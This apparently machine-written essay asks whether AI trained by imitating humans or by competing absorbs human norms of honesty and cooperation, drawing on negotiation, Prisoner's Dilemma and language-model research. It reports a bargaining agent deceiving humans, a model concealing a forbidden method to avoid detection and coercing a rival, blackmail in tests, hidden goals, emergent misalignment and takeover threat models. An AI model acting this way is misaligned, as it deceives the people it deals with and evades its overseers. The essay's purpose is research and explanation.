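# Human norms in machines that learn social skill by imitation or by competition

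## The dispute and the terms it needs

A machine can learn to deal with people, or with other machines on people's behalf, by predicting what humans write and do, or by trying strategies against other agents and keeping those that win. A norm is a shared standard of conduct that people expect of one another and enforce by approval or sanction. Truthfulness in a negotiation is an example, though people follow it inconsistently. Researchers disagree about whether copying people passes on norms of cooperation and honesty along with social skill, and whether competition produces skilled agents without them.

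Two hypothetical agents each bargain with a stranger over some books, hats and balls. One agent, the imitator, has learned from records of human bargaining. The other has learned only from its own winnings. Neither side in a negotiation knows what the items are worth to the other, and both get nothing if the talks fail. An agent could gain by pretending to want the books, then "giving them up" in return for the hats. The imitator would lie about as often as people in the records lied in that position. The other agent would lie if lying had won it more than honesty in past negotiations.

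Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built a similar pair. They collected 5,808 written negotiations between paid online volunteers, in which each person's values for the items added up to 10 points. A network that learned to reproduce these dialogues wrote fluent English but bargained badly. In the deals it reached with humans, it averaged 6.2 points and the humans 7.6. Another version was trained further to raise its own score, and it simulated how the conversation might go before sending each message. In its deals, it averaged 8.0 points and the humans 7.1.

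The agent also feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to it. In one dialogue, the hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it offered to take only the hats. The human accepted and got 6 points, while the agent got all 10 of its possible points. Nobody had programmed this tactic. Lewis and colleagues point out that people in the records were mostly honest, so an agent trained to imitate them was unlikely to produce a deceptive line, even where it would have earned a high reward.

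Their score-trained agent also relied on imitation. It started as the imitator, practised against a frozen copy of the imitator, and went back to imitating humans for one update after every four updates on reward. When the researchers let both sides of the practice conversation learn, the agents' language drifted away from human language. An agent that learns to haggle in English from its winnings alone therefore remains hypothetical.

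### How the agents learn

Imitation learning means training a model to produce what a human demonstrator would produce in the same situation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) write that the aim is for events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. They add that a single mistake can lead to a completely different situation. The standard method, behavioural cloning, adjusts the model until the recorded human actions are as probable as possible. If h is the history so far, a is what the person did next and π(a | h) is the probability that the model gives to a, training maximises the sum of log π(a | h) over the records, which has no term for the outcome of those actions.

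Pretraining applies the same idea to text on a huge scale. A language model learns to predict the next piece of mostly human-written text, and the result is a base model. Post-training is everything that comes later. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chosen example answers, which is still imitation. According to *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025), SFT establishes that the model takes requests and produces responses, and training on human feedback establishes which responses are good. Besides human approval, reward can come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, or from another language model's verdicts, as the safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*. Current systems combine imitation and reward training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), by Cohen,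 Hutter and colleagues, describes all leading language models as reward-trained agents kept close to a purely predictive base model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. After each practice dialogue in the bargaining experiment, the program raised the probability of the words the agent had used if its score was above a running average, and lowered it if the score was below. Suppose an honest offer earns 6 points, while a lie earns 8 if the partner believes it and 0 if the partner sees through it and leaves. If partners believe the lie 80 per cent of the time, lying averages 6.4 points and RL pushes the agent towards lying. If they believe it 70 per cent of the time, lying averages 5.6 points and RL pushes the agent towards honesty. By contrast, a perfect imitator of people who lie 5 per cent of the time lies 5 per cent of the time in both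 cases.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold in games that reward cooperation with humans, even with more computing power.

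### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the evidence on cooperation comes from games simpler than haggling. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect (act selfishly). The payoffs below list the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
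|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 points rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

People do not reliably cooperate here. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites meta-analyses that put the average human cooperation rate in one-shot versions at about 37 per cent. A faithful imitator of those players would defect most of the time, so following human norms is not the same as behaving well.

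Repeating the game can make cooperation the best strategy. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and let w be the chance that there is another round. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) on average, steady defection earns 5 + w/(1 − w), and defecting every other round earns 5/(1 − w²). At w = 0.9 these come to 30, 14 and about 26. Cooperation is the best reply whenever w is at least two thirds, which means the game lasts three rounds or more on average. An agent with no regard for norms will cooperate under those conditions, so we can learn little about why an agent cooperates from a high cooperation rate in a long game.

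### Skill, knowledge and motive

Debates about the two training routes often conflate three things that can exist separately. Social skill is the ability to read and influence others, which includes guessing what a partner values or when they will give in. Knowledge of norms is knowing what people expect of one another and what they do to violators. Being moved by norms means following them even when breaking them would be beneficial and nobody would find out. A good con artist, for example, has the first two but is not moved by norms.

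Machines can have the same gap. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that an algorithm built to maximise an objective turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Such an agent needs to know the norm well, if only to hide when it breaks it. In a cruder version of this, the bargaining agents would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suspect this happened because such openings mostly came at the end of the human dialogues, so the agents' simulations predicted that the partner would accept whatever came next.

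Some evidence suggests that skill and cooperativeness vary separately in language models too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that models from different companies play competitive games similarly, while their cooperation differs 48-fold. A model can also be strong in one skill and weaker in another. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 classical strategies and matched or outperformed the best of them, but they adapted more slowly than people when an opponent switched strategy halfway through.

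Motive is hard to test. In his essay on loss functions, Byrnes limits his claims to behaviour and leaves open whether language models have deeper motivations. But an experimenter can hold the temptation fixed, vary the chance of discovery or the number of rounds left, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Cooperation is also distinct from honesty. Deceit helped produce the deal over the hats, yet the deal was cooperative by any ordinary measure. Both sides accepted it, both did better than with no deal, and neither could have got more without the other getting less. Conversely, an agent that announces it will defect, and then does, is honest but uncooperative. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without conversation, agents cannot lie, so results from that game cannot show whether an agent is truthful.

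### The two claims

Jan Leike and colleagues made the case for imitation briefly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), writing that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too. Byrnes agrees that this holds by default, because the people the models imitate are mostly not ruthless. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction. Their argument covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out an imitator that cheats as often as people do.

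Leike and colleagues caution that human thinking may be hard to recover from actions alone, and that the imitation has to hold up in situations no demonstrator faced. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to the first caveat. Small agents that imitated recorded human interactions did not recover the norms behind the coordination, while language models whose prompts spelled out those norms scored about 2.5 times as high as with a plain prompt. This is evidence against the imitation claim for agents that see only what people did, but weaker evidence against pretraining on text, in which people also state their norms, argue over them and complain about violators. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a different objection, that human decisions come out of planning, so a good enough imitator may end up with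 a planning process of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer several such arguments and find each implausible.

The argument that competition produces skill without norms is based on how search works. Byrnes sees only two practical ways for an AI to find the actions that achieve something difficult: it can imitate, or it can search for whatever brings about the desired outcome. RL and planning algorithms search, so they follow a norm only if the objective includes it or if breaking it would make the objective harder to achieve. Byrnes's evidence is largely the experience of people who built such agents before language models became dominant. He says these systems were ruthless unless their programmers went out of their way to prevent it.

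The weak point is the phrase "costs something", because other people can impose costs. When the hard-bargaining agent met real humans, many of them left with nothing rather than give in. Agreement fell to 57 per cent, from 77 per cent with the plain imitator. If failed talks count as zero, the hard bargainer averaged 4.6 points against humans and the imitator 4.7, so hard bargaining brought no gain. The agent had practised on a frozen imitator that almost never refused a deal, so it had no chance to learn that people punish greed. Competition against partners who remember, refuse and retaliate might teach something closer to a norm, and human evolution may be a case of this. The claim about competition depends on the further question of whether restraint learned this way would outlast the threat of punishment.

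### What "alien" could mean

People who expect competition to produce strange agents often call such agents alien. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that players used the word for the moves of DeepMind's self-taught Go program. The term covers at least three properties, and each needs its own test.

An agent is illegible when it follows conventions that outsiders cannot read. A convention is an arbitrary but stable way of coordinating that works because others follow it too. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, since agents that learned to communicate from scratch in a cooperative game would almost certainly not settle on English. The test for illegibility compares the agent's score when paired with strangers to its score among copies of itself. Self-taught agents are not always illegible. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding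 new light on chess shogi and Go*, the self-taught program AlphaZero arrived at common human chess ideas about openings, king safety and pawn structure, as well as new ones.

An agent is exploitative if it gains at its partner's expense. The measure here is how much less the partner earns than it would with an ordinary partner. In the bargaining experiment, two imitators facing each other earned about 5.5 points each. Against the agent that trained on reward and planned ahead, the imitator averaged 4.2 points and its opponent 8.3.

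An agent can also be indifferent to norms, meaning that only the consequences of a breach affect what it does. None of the three implies the others. A startling Go move breaks no norm, a swindler who speaks perfect English breaks norms but is legible, and an indifferent agent may follow every norm for as long as someone is watching.

### Where the question comes from

The idea that rivalry breeds intelligence is older than machine learning. One theory, which goes back to a 1976 essay by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, holds that human intelligence evolved mainly because people needed to manipulate others in their group. As group members became cleverer, manipulating them took more intelligence, which created pressure for further gains.

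Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, turned this into a research programme for AI. They start with someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the task becomes Go. Each player's improvement sets the other a new problem, and Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. The idea appealed to them partly because researchers were building training environments by hand and could not keep that up indefinitely.

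In their account, cooperation matters as much as competition. A group that overfishes a lake faces a social dilemma, and may solve it with a rule and a penalty. Someone then has to take on the burden of enforcing the rule, which creates a new dilemma, and a society that hires watchmen needs a way to oversee them. On this view, interaction can produce norms and institutions.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence may not lead to progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, learners can go in circles, forgetting and rediscovering the same strategies. They think humans escaped such loops through an exceptionally long cultural memory, with people copying one another's innovations accurately enough to build on them. So although their manifesto promotes learning by interaction, much of the accumulation it describes happens through imitation.

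## What a model copies when it learns to predict human text

People pass on much of what they know in writing, and a good deal of that writing concerns how they treat one another, including contracts, apologies and ransom notes. Whether a language model learns norms from this writing in pretraining depends on what counts as a good prediction.

### The prediction objective

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position t, the model reads all the earlier tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower the average cross-entropy loss over the T tokens of the text:

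L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Learning to predict human text is behavioural cloning, with the writer as the demonstrator and the next token as the action. If the logarithms are to base 2, the loss is in bits. The loss is zero for a token to which the model assigned a probability of 100 per cent, 1 bit at 50 per cent, and 6.6 bits at 1 per cent.

Let q(x) be how often people continue a given text with token x. The model's expected loss at that point is the entropy of q, which no predictor can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from q. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal q, so an ideal predictor gives each token the same probability as its frequency in human text, with no extra weight for the wisest or most common choice.

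Norms shape those frequencies. Suppose that 20 per cent of stories in which someone promises a brother a lift to the airport and then oversleeps continue with an apology, compared with 1 per cent of stories in general (both figures are invented). A model that ignores the promise and predicts an apology 1 per cent of the time loses an average of 1.34 bits when predicting whether one follows. A model that has learned the connection loses 0.72 bits. People usually keep their promises, and when they don't, somebody tends to blame them or they make an excuse. Each of these regularities lowers the loss a little for a model that keeps track of who owes what to whom.

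*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a real example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A base model completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the finished story, David writes a lukewarm reference. This is a small betrayal, and it is also a good prediction of how the story would continue. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what each character wants, what Linda doesn't know, and what people do when friendship and ambition conflict.

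### From predicting to acting

To produce text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Other software can then send the text as an email or run it as a command, which turns a prediction of what a person would do into an action. Early assistants needed little more than this. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the model continue.

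Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, finds the way base models learn from text so strange that he calls it a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like. They may take it up if they admire the skateboarder, but they become less likely to if they despise the skateboarder. According to Byrnes, people imitate only when they want to. A base model doesn't need that desire, because training it on text where the letter "a" comes next directly makes it output "a" in that position.

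### Conduct that depends on context

The vertical bar in the formula means "given". The model learns what people write given everything that came before, so it copies how people behave in a particular context rather than how they behave on average.

Suppose 4 per cent of all messages in a collection from sellers to customers are false. High-pressure sales supply a tenth of the messages, and 30 per cent of those are false, so the rate everywhere else is about 1.1 per cent. In a high-pressure sale, a model that predicts these messages perfectly would write false messages 30 per cent of the time. A company that had tested the model on a random sample of situations would have measured 4 per cent and expected the same rate in high-pressure sales.

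The model often has to infer what kind of situation it is in. Suppose the phrase "offer ends tonight" appears in 60 per cent of high-pressure messages and 10 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the phrase raises the probability of a high-pressure sale from 10 to 40 per cent. If it carries no other information about honesty, the model now lies about 13 per cent of the time without being asked to.

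The model's predictions also depend on its own earlier messages. Suppose a third of the sellers in high-pressure sales lie in 90 per cent of their messages and the rest never lie, so that 30 per cent of all messages are false. Once the model has written one lie, only a lying seller could have written the conversation so far, and the chance that the next message is false rises to 90 per cent. If its first message is honest, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Two copies of the same model in the same sale could therefore behave very differently because of one random draw at the start.

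Real models predict imperfectly, and developers change them after pretraining, so their rates are unlikely to be this tidy. Text is also an uneven record of how people behave. Byrnes points out that much of the training data is fiction or raw data, and murder is more common in novels than in real life.

### The case that norms come with the text

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that pretraining passes on a good deal of human morality. In its account, language models get their competence from text by people who cared about the difference between help and harm. Much of language consists of commitments. Someone who makes an excuse, for example, accepts that there was a standard to meet. A model can't learn what such words mean without learning how people use them. The essay concludes that a system whose skill consists in applying these norms may be incapable of indifference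 to them. Such a system would differ from the machine often pictured in older warnings about AI, which understood human values perfectly well but pursued some other objective.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports, since con artists know these norms too. The essay discusses a similar objection, that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't necessarily a saint. Its reply is that a system trained on the whole range of human moral life has at least absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. This claim is easier to believe because it is only about knowing norms, not being moved by them. A developer who wants an honest assistant can strengthen a pattern that the base model already has.

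The essay also names two findings that would count against its view. The first is that base models show no tendency towards human behaviour that varies with the framing of the prompt. Any competent predictor would show such a tendency and pass this test, including one that had learned only to write convincing villains. The second, which would be much more damaging, is that post-training can align an agent whose earlier training used no human language, demonstrations or feedback as readily as it aligns a language model.

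The Cosmos Institute says that models inherit "all of us", including our bad conduct. Its essay discusses Anthropic's report on the Mythos model, which in rare cases reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. Playing an executive in a simulated market, Mythos made a competitor dependent on its supplies and threatened to cut them off. The essay compares this misconduct to what people do under pressure, but the resemblance is weak evidence about where the conduct came from, because reward training could teach any agent to cut corners. The essay also cites a more informative experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation and traced it largely to pretraining. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test.

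Cohen and Hutter's claim concerns only extinction. They answer six objections to it, most of which suppose that some part of the imitator acquires aims of its own. In one, the part that models human planning finds that controlling humanity would help with whatever it is planning. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner only returns a plan. The imitator uses the plan to guess what a person would do, and nothing connects the plan to the outside world. They add that people plan rather lazily, so predicting what they do doesn't require the kind of planning that would seize all available resources.

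In another story, the part that decides which calculations to run might seek more computers so that it can predict better. But its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that it has no influence on the world. In a third story, a hidden agent imitates people faithfully during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goals once in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this agent only approves the work of the part that imitates. "A rock could do that", they write, and training would tend to put the agent's parameters to better use. They are less confident about this answer because it depends on how the network is built.

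The remaining three objections concern what the imitator takes its data to be. The first is that "achieve this in the best possible way" is perhaps a simpler pattern than "achieve this as a person would", so the model learns it instead. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit the whole record, in which no one has ever taken over the world just to be sure of finishing a task. The second is that the model might come to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continue it. They reply that a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works, so a faithful imitation wouldn't contain one. The third is that the predictor might explain its data as a broadcast from intelligent beings, who slip in well-timed errors to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter think a theory that keeps the data and leaves out the beings would be simpler.

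These replies are persuasive if the model imitates well. The reply about the takeover story also relies on the assumption that a predictor's output is always something a person could have written, and that assumption can be challenged.

### Predictors and the people they predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text is not merely a copy of humans, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. He gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model would have to factor the product to predict the primes, which is vastly harder when they are large. Similarly, when a scientific paper reports the result of an experiment, the model has to guess that result without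 running the experiment. To predict a person's mistake, the model has to know them well enough to tell which mistake they will make.

Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system that solved this task thought as humans do. He compares the model to an actress, who can portray a character's errors without being equally prone to error herself.

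The examples show that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Some readers who replied beneath Yudkowsky's essay accepted this but thought it didn't establish the claim in the title. One objected that being a human has no ceiling either, since a cleverer person does it better, so the essay compares a task with a level of performance. The examples give even less support for a claim about norms, because they all concern ability, and a system that factors numbers in an entirely inhuman way could still apologise when people do.

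The list of primes raises a problem for Cohen and Hutter's reply about the takeover story. When a text appears to contain facts that took its writer years to discover, a good enough predictor would supply those facts. It would then have to supply a workable plan when predicting a document presented as a historian's account of a successful coup. However, a model trained on today's text would have good reason to attribute such a document to a novelist.

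Byrnes thinks the image of the actress rests on a mistake about prediction. When people predict something, they form an expectation and then decide separately what to do about it, based on what they want. Pretraining has no separate step for that decision, though people naturally imagine one in a language model, as if someone behind the mask could stop playing along.

Byrnes asks the reader to picture Ahmed standing in a queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns what Ahmed wants and what the queue leads to, but nothing about what ought to be, so they have no reason to join unless they already like ice cream. Pretraining a model on what people write in Ahmed's position, however, makes it more likely to write the same. Byrnes holds that the model also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour. By the same reasoning, when a base model writes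 something kind, a reader can infer, roughly as they would about a person, that it is probably not hiding a ruthless scheme.

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that if an AI is a next-token predictor, then a human described at the same level is a next-sensation predictor. If that is right, we can infer little about the motives of either from the word "predictor".

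Byrnes has the better argument for situations like those in the training text, because any private motive that showed up in the output would raise the loss, and Yudkowsky's examples give no reason to expect one. Neither argument settles what happens far from the training text. Byrnes warns that models may not generalise as people do, and mentions jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

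Byrnes also roughly estimates how much of a current model's skill is imitation. He says 99 per cent of the explanation for a skilful output is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. In an example he calls somewhat made up, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining and 30 per cent after all the reward training. Measured in bits, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95 per cent, but the other 8 bits still multiply the probability by 300. The same 300-fold increase could turn something that people do once in a thousand times into something a model does almost one time in three. A small amount of post-training can therefore matter a great deal for norms, even if it teaches nothing new. Separately, Byrnes expects much more capable systems to depend less on imitation.

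### The characters in the text

A model that learns to predict internet text has to imitate many different people, including saints, spammers and politicians such as Barack Obama. Marks and colleagues compare it to an author who must understand every character. On their account, pretraining gives the model a large repertoire of personas, which are consistent characters it can produce. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to.

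The predictor inferred from the first lie what sort of seller was writing, and Marks and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works in much the same way. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. For example, a developer may want a model to keep its instructions confidential. If training rewards the model for claiming to have no instructions, Marks and colleagues expect it to become a character who is more willing to lie. Training it to say that it can't share them avoids the problem.

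Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues is behaviour that no developer would have wanted. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the stock goal of rogue AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal.

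The model also learns to imitate liars and villains, including fictional ones. If this account is right, a model's dangerous conduct should have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment, and researchers can look for them inside the model. A 2025 study by Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much like an assistant they are behaving. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

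Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and one of their own experiments doesn't fit it well. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, with heads meaning a harmless probability problem and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it gave heads an 88 per cent chance and tails 1 per cent. In a set of such tests, the base model typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences affected the result even though it wasn't speaking, which shouldn't happen if the model is a neutral engine for simulating characters. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence from inside models may be lopsided, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns that post-training created.

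### Narrow training and broad misconduct

If a model infers character from conduct, teaching it one kind of wrongdoing should lead it to other kinds that the same sort of person would commit. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned safety-trained models on answers to programming requests, in which the code contained security holes. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful replies to general prompts. According to Marks and colleagues, such a model may express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

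Betley and colleagues found that the effect didn't appear when they fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. If fine-tuning on flawed code merely weakened a model's safety training, the educational version should have done the same damage. The result fits the persona account well, since someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one for a lesson is probably a teacher. Developers now use this difference in inoculation prompting, where they reword the training request to ask explicitly for the insecure code. A model trained this way doesn't become broadly misaligned.

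Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a component of its internal activity that they named the "toxic persona" feature. Turning the feature up increased misaligned behaviour, and turning it down suppressed that behaviour. The feature was also active when the model processed pretraining documents that quoted morally questionable characters. At least in this model, the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a character type the model had already learned in pretraining.

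### What the text says about AI

An assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, so the characters it draws on include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Models can also learn a behavior from a description of it. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German without having seen examples of Pangolin doing so. A model might therefore learn how to behave from what people say machines do, even where human behavior would be a better guide.

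In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text that the researchers had filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with villainous machines from fiction. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

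Each of the test's 4,174 scenarios had two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. For example, an AI designing its successor might have to choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

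| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each scenario has two options, so a model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent. This makes the rise from 45 to 51 per cent hard to interpret, and it didn't extend to the scenarios that the researchers had kept back. The fall to 9 per cent is far too large to explain by guessing, and it also appeared in those scenarios. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that the AIs in the good documents often consider the harmful action and then decide against it, whereas the model trained without any discussion of AI had been trained on almost no examples of a machine facing such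 a choice.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. Adding the good documents only in a last short stage of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2 and 13.2 per cent respectively.

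The models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting under temptation. The researchers could afford only one training run for each mixture of text, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. In their tests, the approach also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

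## What agents learn when they train only against one another

Unlike a language model, which begins with a record of human conduct, an agent that learns only from competition begins with the rules of a game, a score and usually some random moves. Any norm-like behavior it develops has to come from the game and the other players.

### How learning leads to defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is at least 1 point however the partner behaves.

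If the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's average score is 3pq + (1 − p)(1 + 4q). The slope of this score in p is −(1 + q), which is always negative. RL changes behaviour in the direction that raises the score, so every learning step lowers p. The partner's learning lowers q in the same way.

Suppose both agents begin by cooperating half the time, and each averages 2.25 points. If only one of them drops to 40 per cent, its average rises to 2.40 and the other's falls to 1.90. But both agents face the same incentive, so both drop to 40 per cent and each averages 2.04. Both keep cooperating less until they always defect and get 1 point each. This can happen without either agent being hostile to the other, or even having a notion that another agent exists.

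Agents can do better when the game is repeated, because each can base its next move on what the other did. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested Q-learners, which estimate the long-run score of each action in each situation and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Some kept their estimates in a table and others used small neural networks. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more trouble against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing as it learned. Agents that remembered more past moves and experimented for longer did best.

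Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a starker result with agents that had only five adjustable numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each agent lost 1 point a round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. After 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners were losing an average of 1.98 points a round, so they were defecting almost all the time. The result was the same when the researchers gave the agents the exact slope of their score, so noisy data cannot explain it.

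They also tried a game that gives agents more choices, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners with small neural networks picked up every coin they could reach. When both agents do this, each has an expected score of zero.

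### Bluffing and empty messages

A similar process can produce deception. In a very simple form of poker, Ann is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and Ben's hand beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. The pot holds 10 coins. Ann can bet another 10, and Ben can then fold, which gives her the pot, or match her bet. If Ann doesn't bet, they show their hands and the winner takes the pot.

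If Ann bets only when her hand is strong, Ben should fold every time she bets, and she averages 5 coins a game. If she bets on every hand, Ben should always match her. She then gains 20 coins with a strong hand and loses 10 with a weak one, so she still averages 5. But if she bets on every strong hand and half of her weak ones, one in three of her bets is a bluff, and she averages 7.5 coins whether Ben folds or matches.

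This is Ann's part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Ben's part is to match half of her bets. An RL agent playing as Ann could learn to bluff without representing what Ben believes. As long as opponents fold more than half the time, betting on a weak hand earns more than showing it, and training makes bluffs more common. If opponents start matching more than half the time, bluffs lose coins and training makes them rarer.

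Poker players expect bluffing, so Ann breaks no norm. Ben may even know exactly how often she bluffs. But the same learning process would work the same way in a setting where people expect honesty, unless dishonesty lowered the score.

Suppose Ann and Ben are playing poker, and Ann can talk before she bets. If some remark made Ben more likely to fold, she would make it with weak hands too, so Ben would have no reason to heed it. Talk is worth nothing between ideal opponents in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player can guarantee at least what they would get without talk, Ann by saying the same thing whatever her hand and Ben by ignoring her. Since their winnings always add up to the same total, neither can get more than this if the other plays well.

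Bargainers are different because they share some interests. If one mainly wants the hats and the other mainly wants the books, both gain by saying so. Their messages can then carry information, which a liar can also exploit.

### Strategies people did not expect

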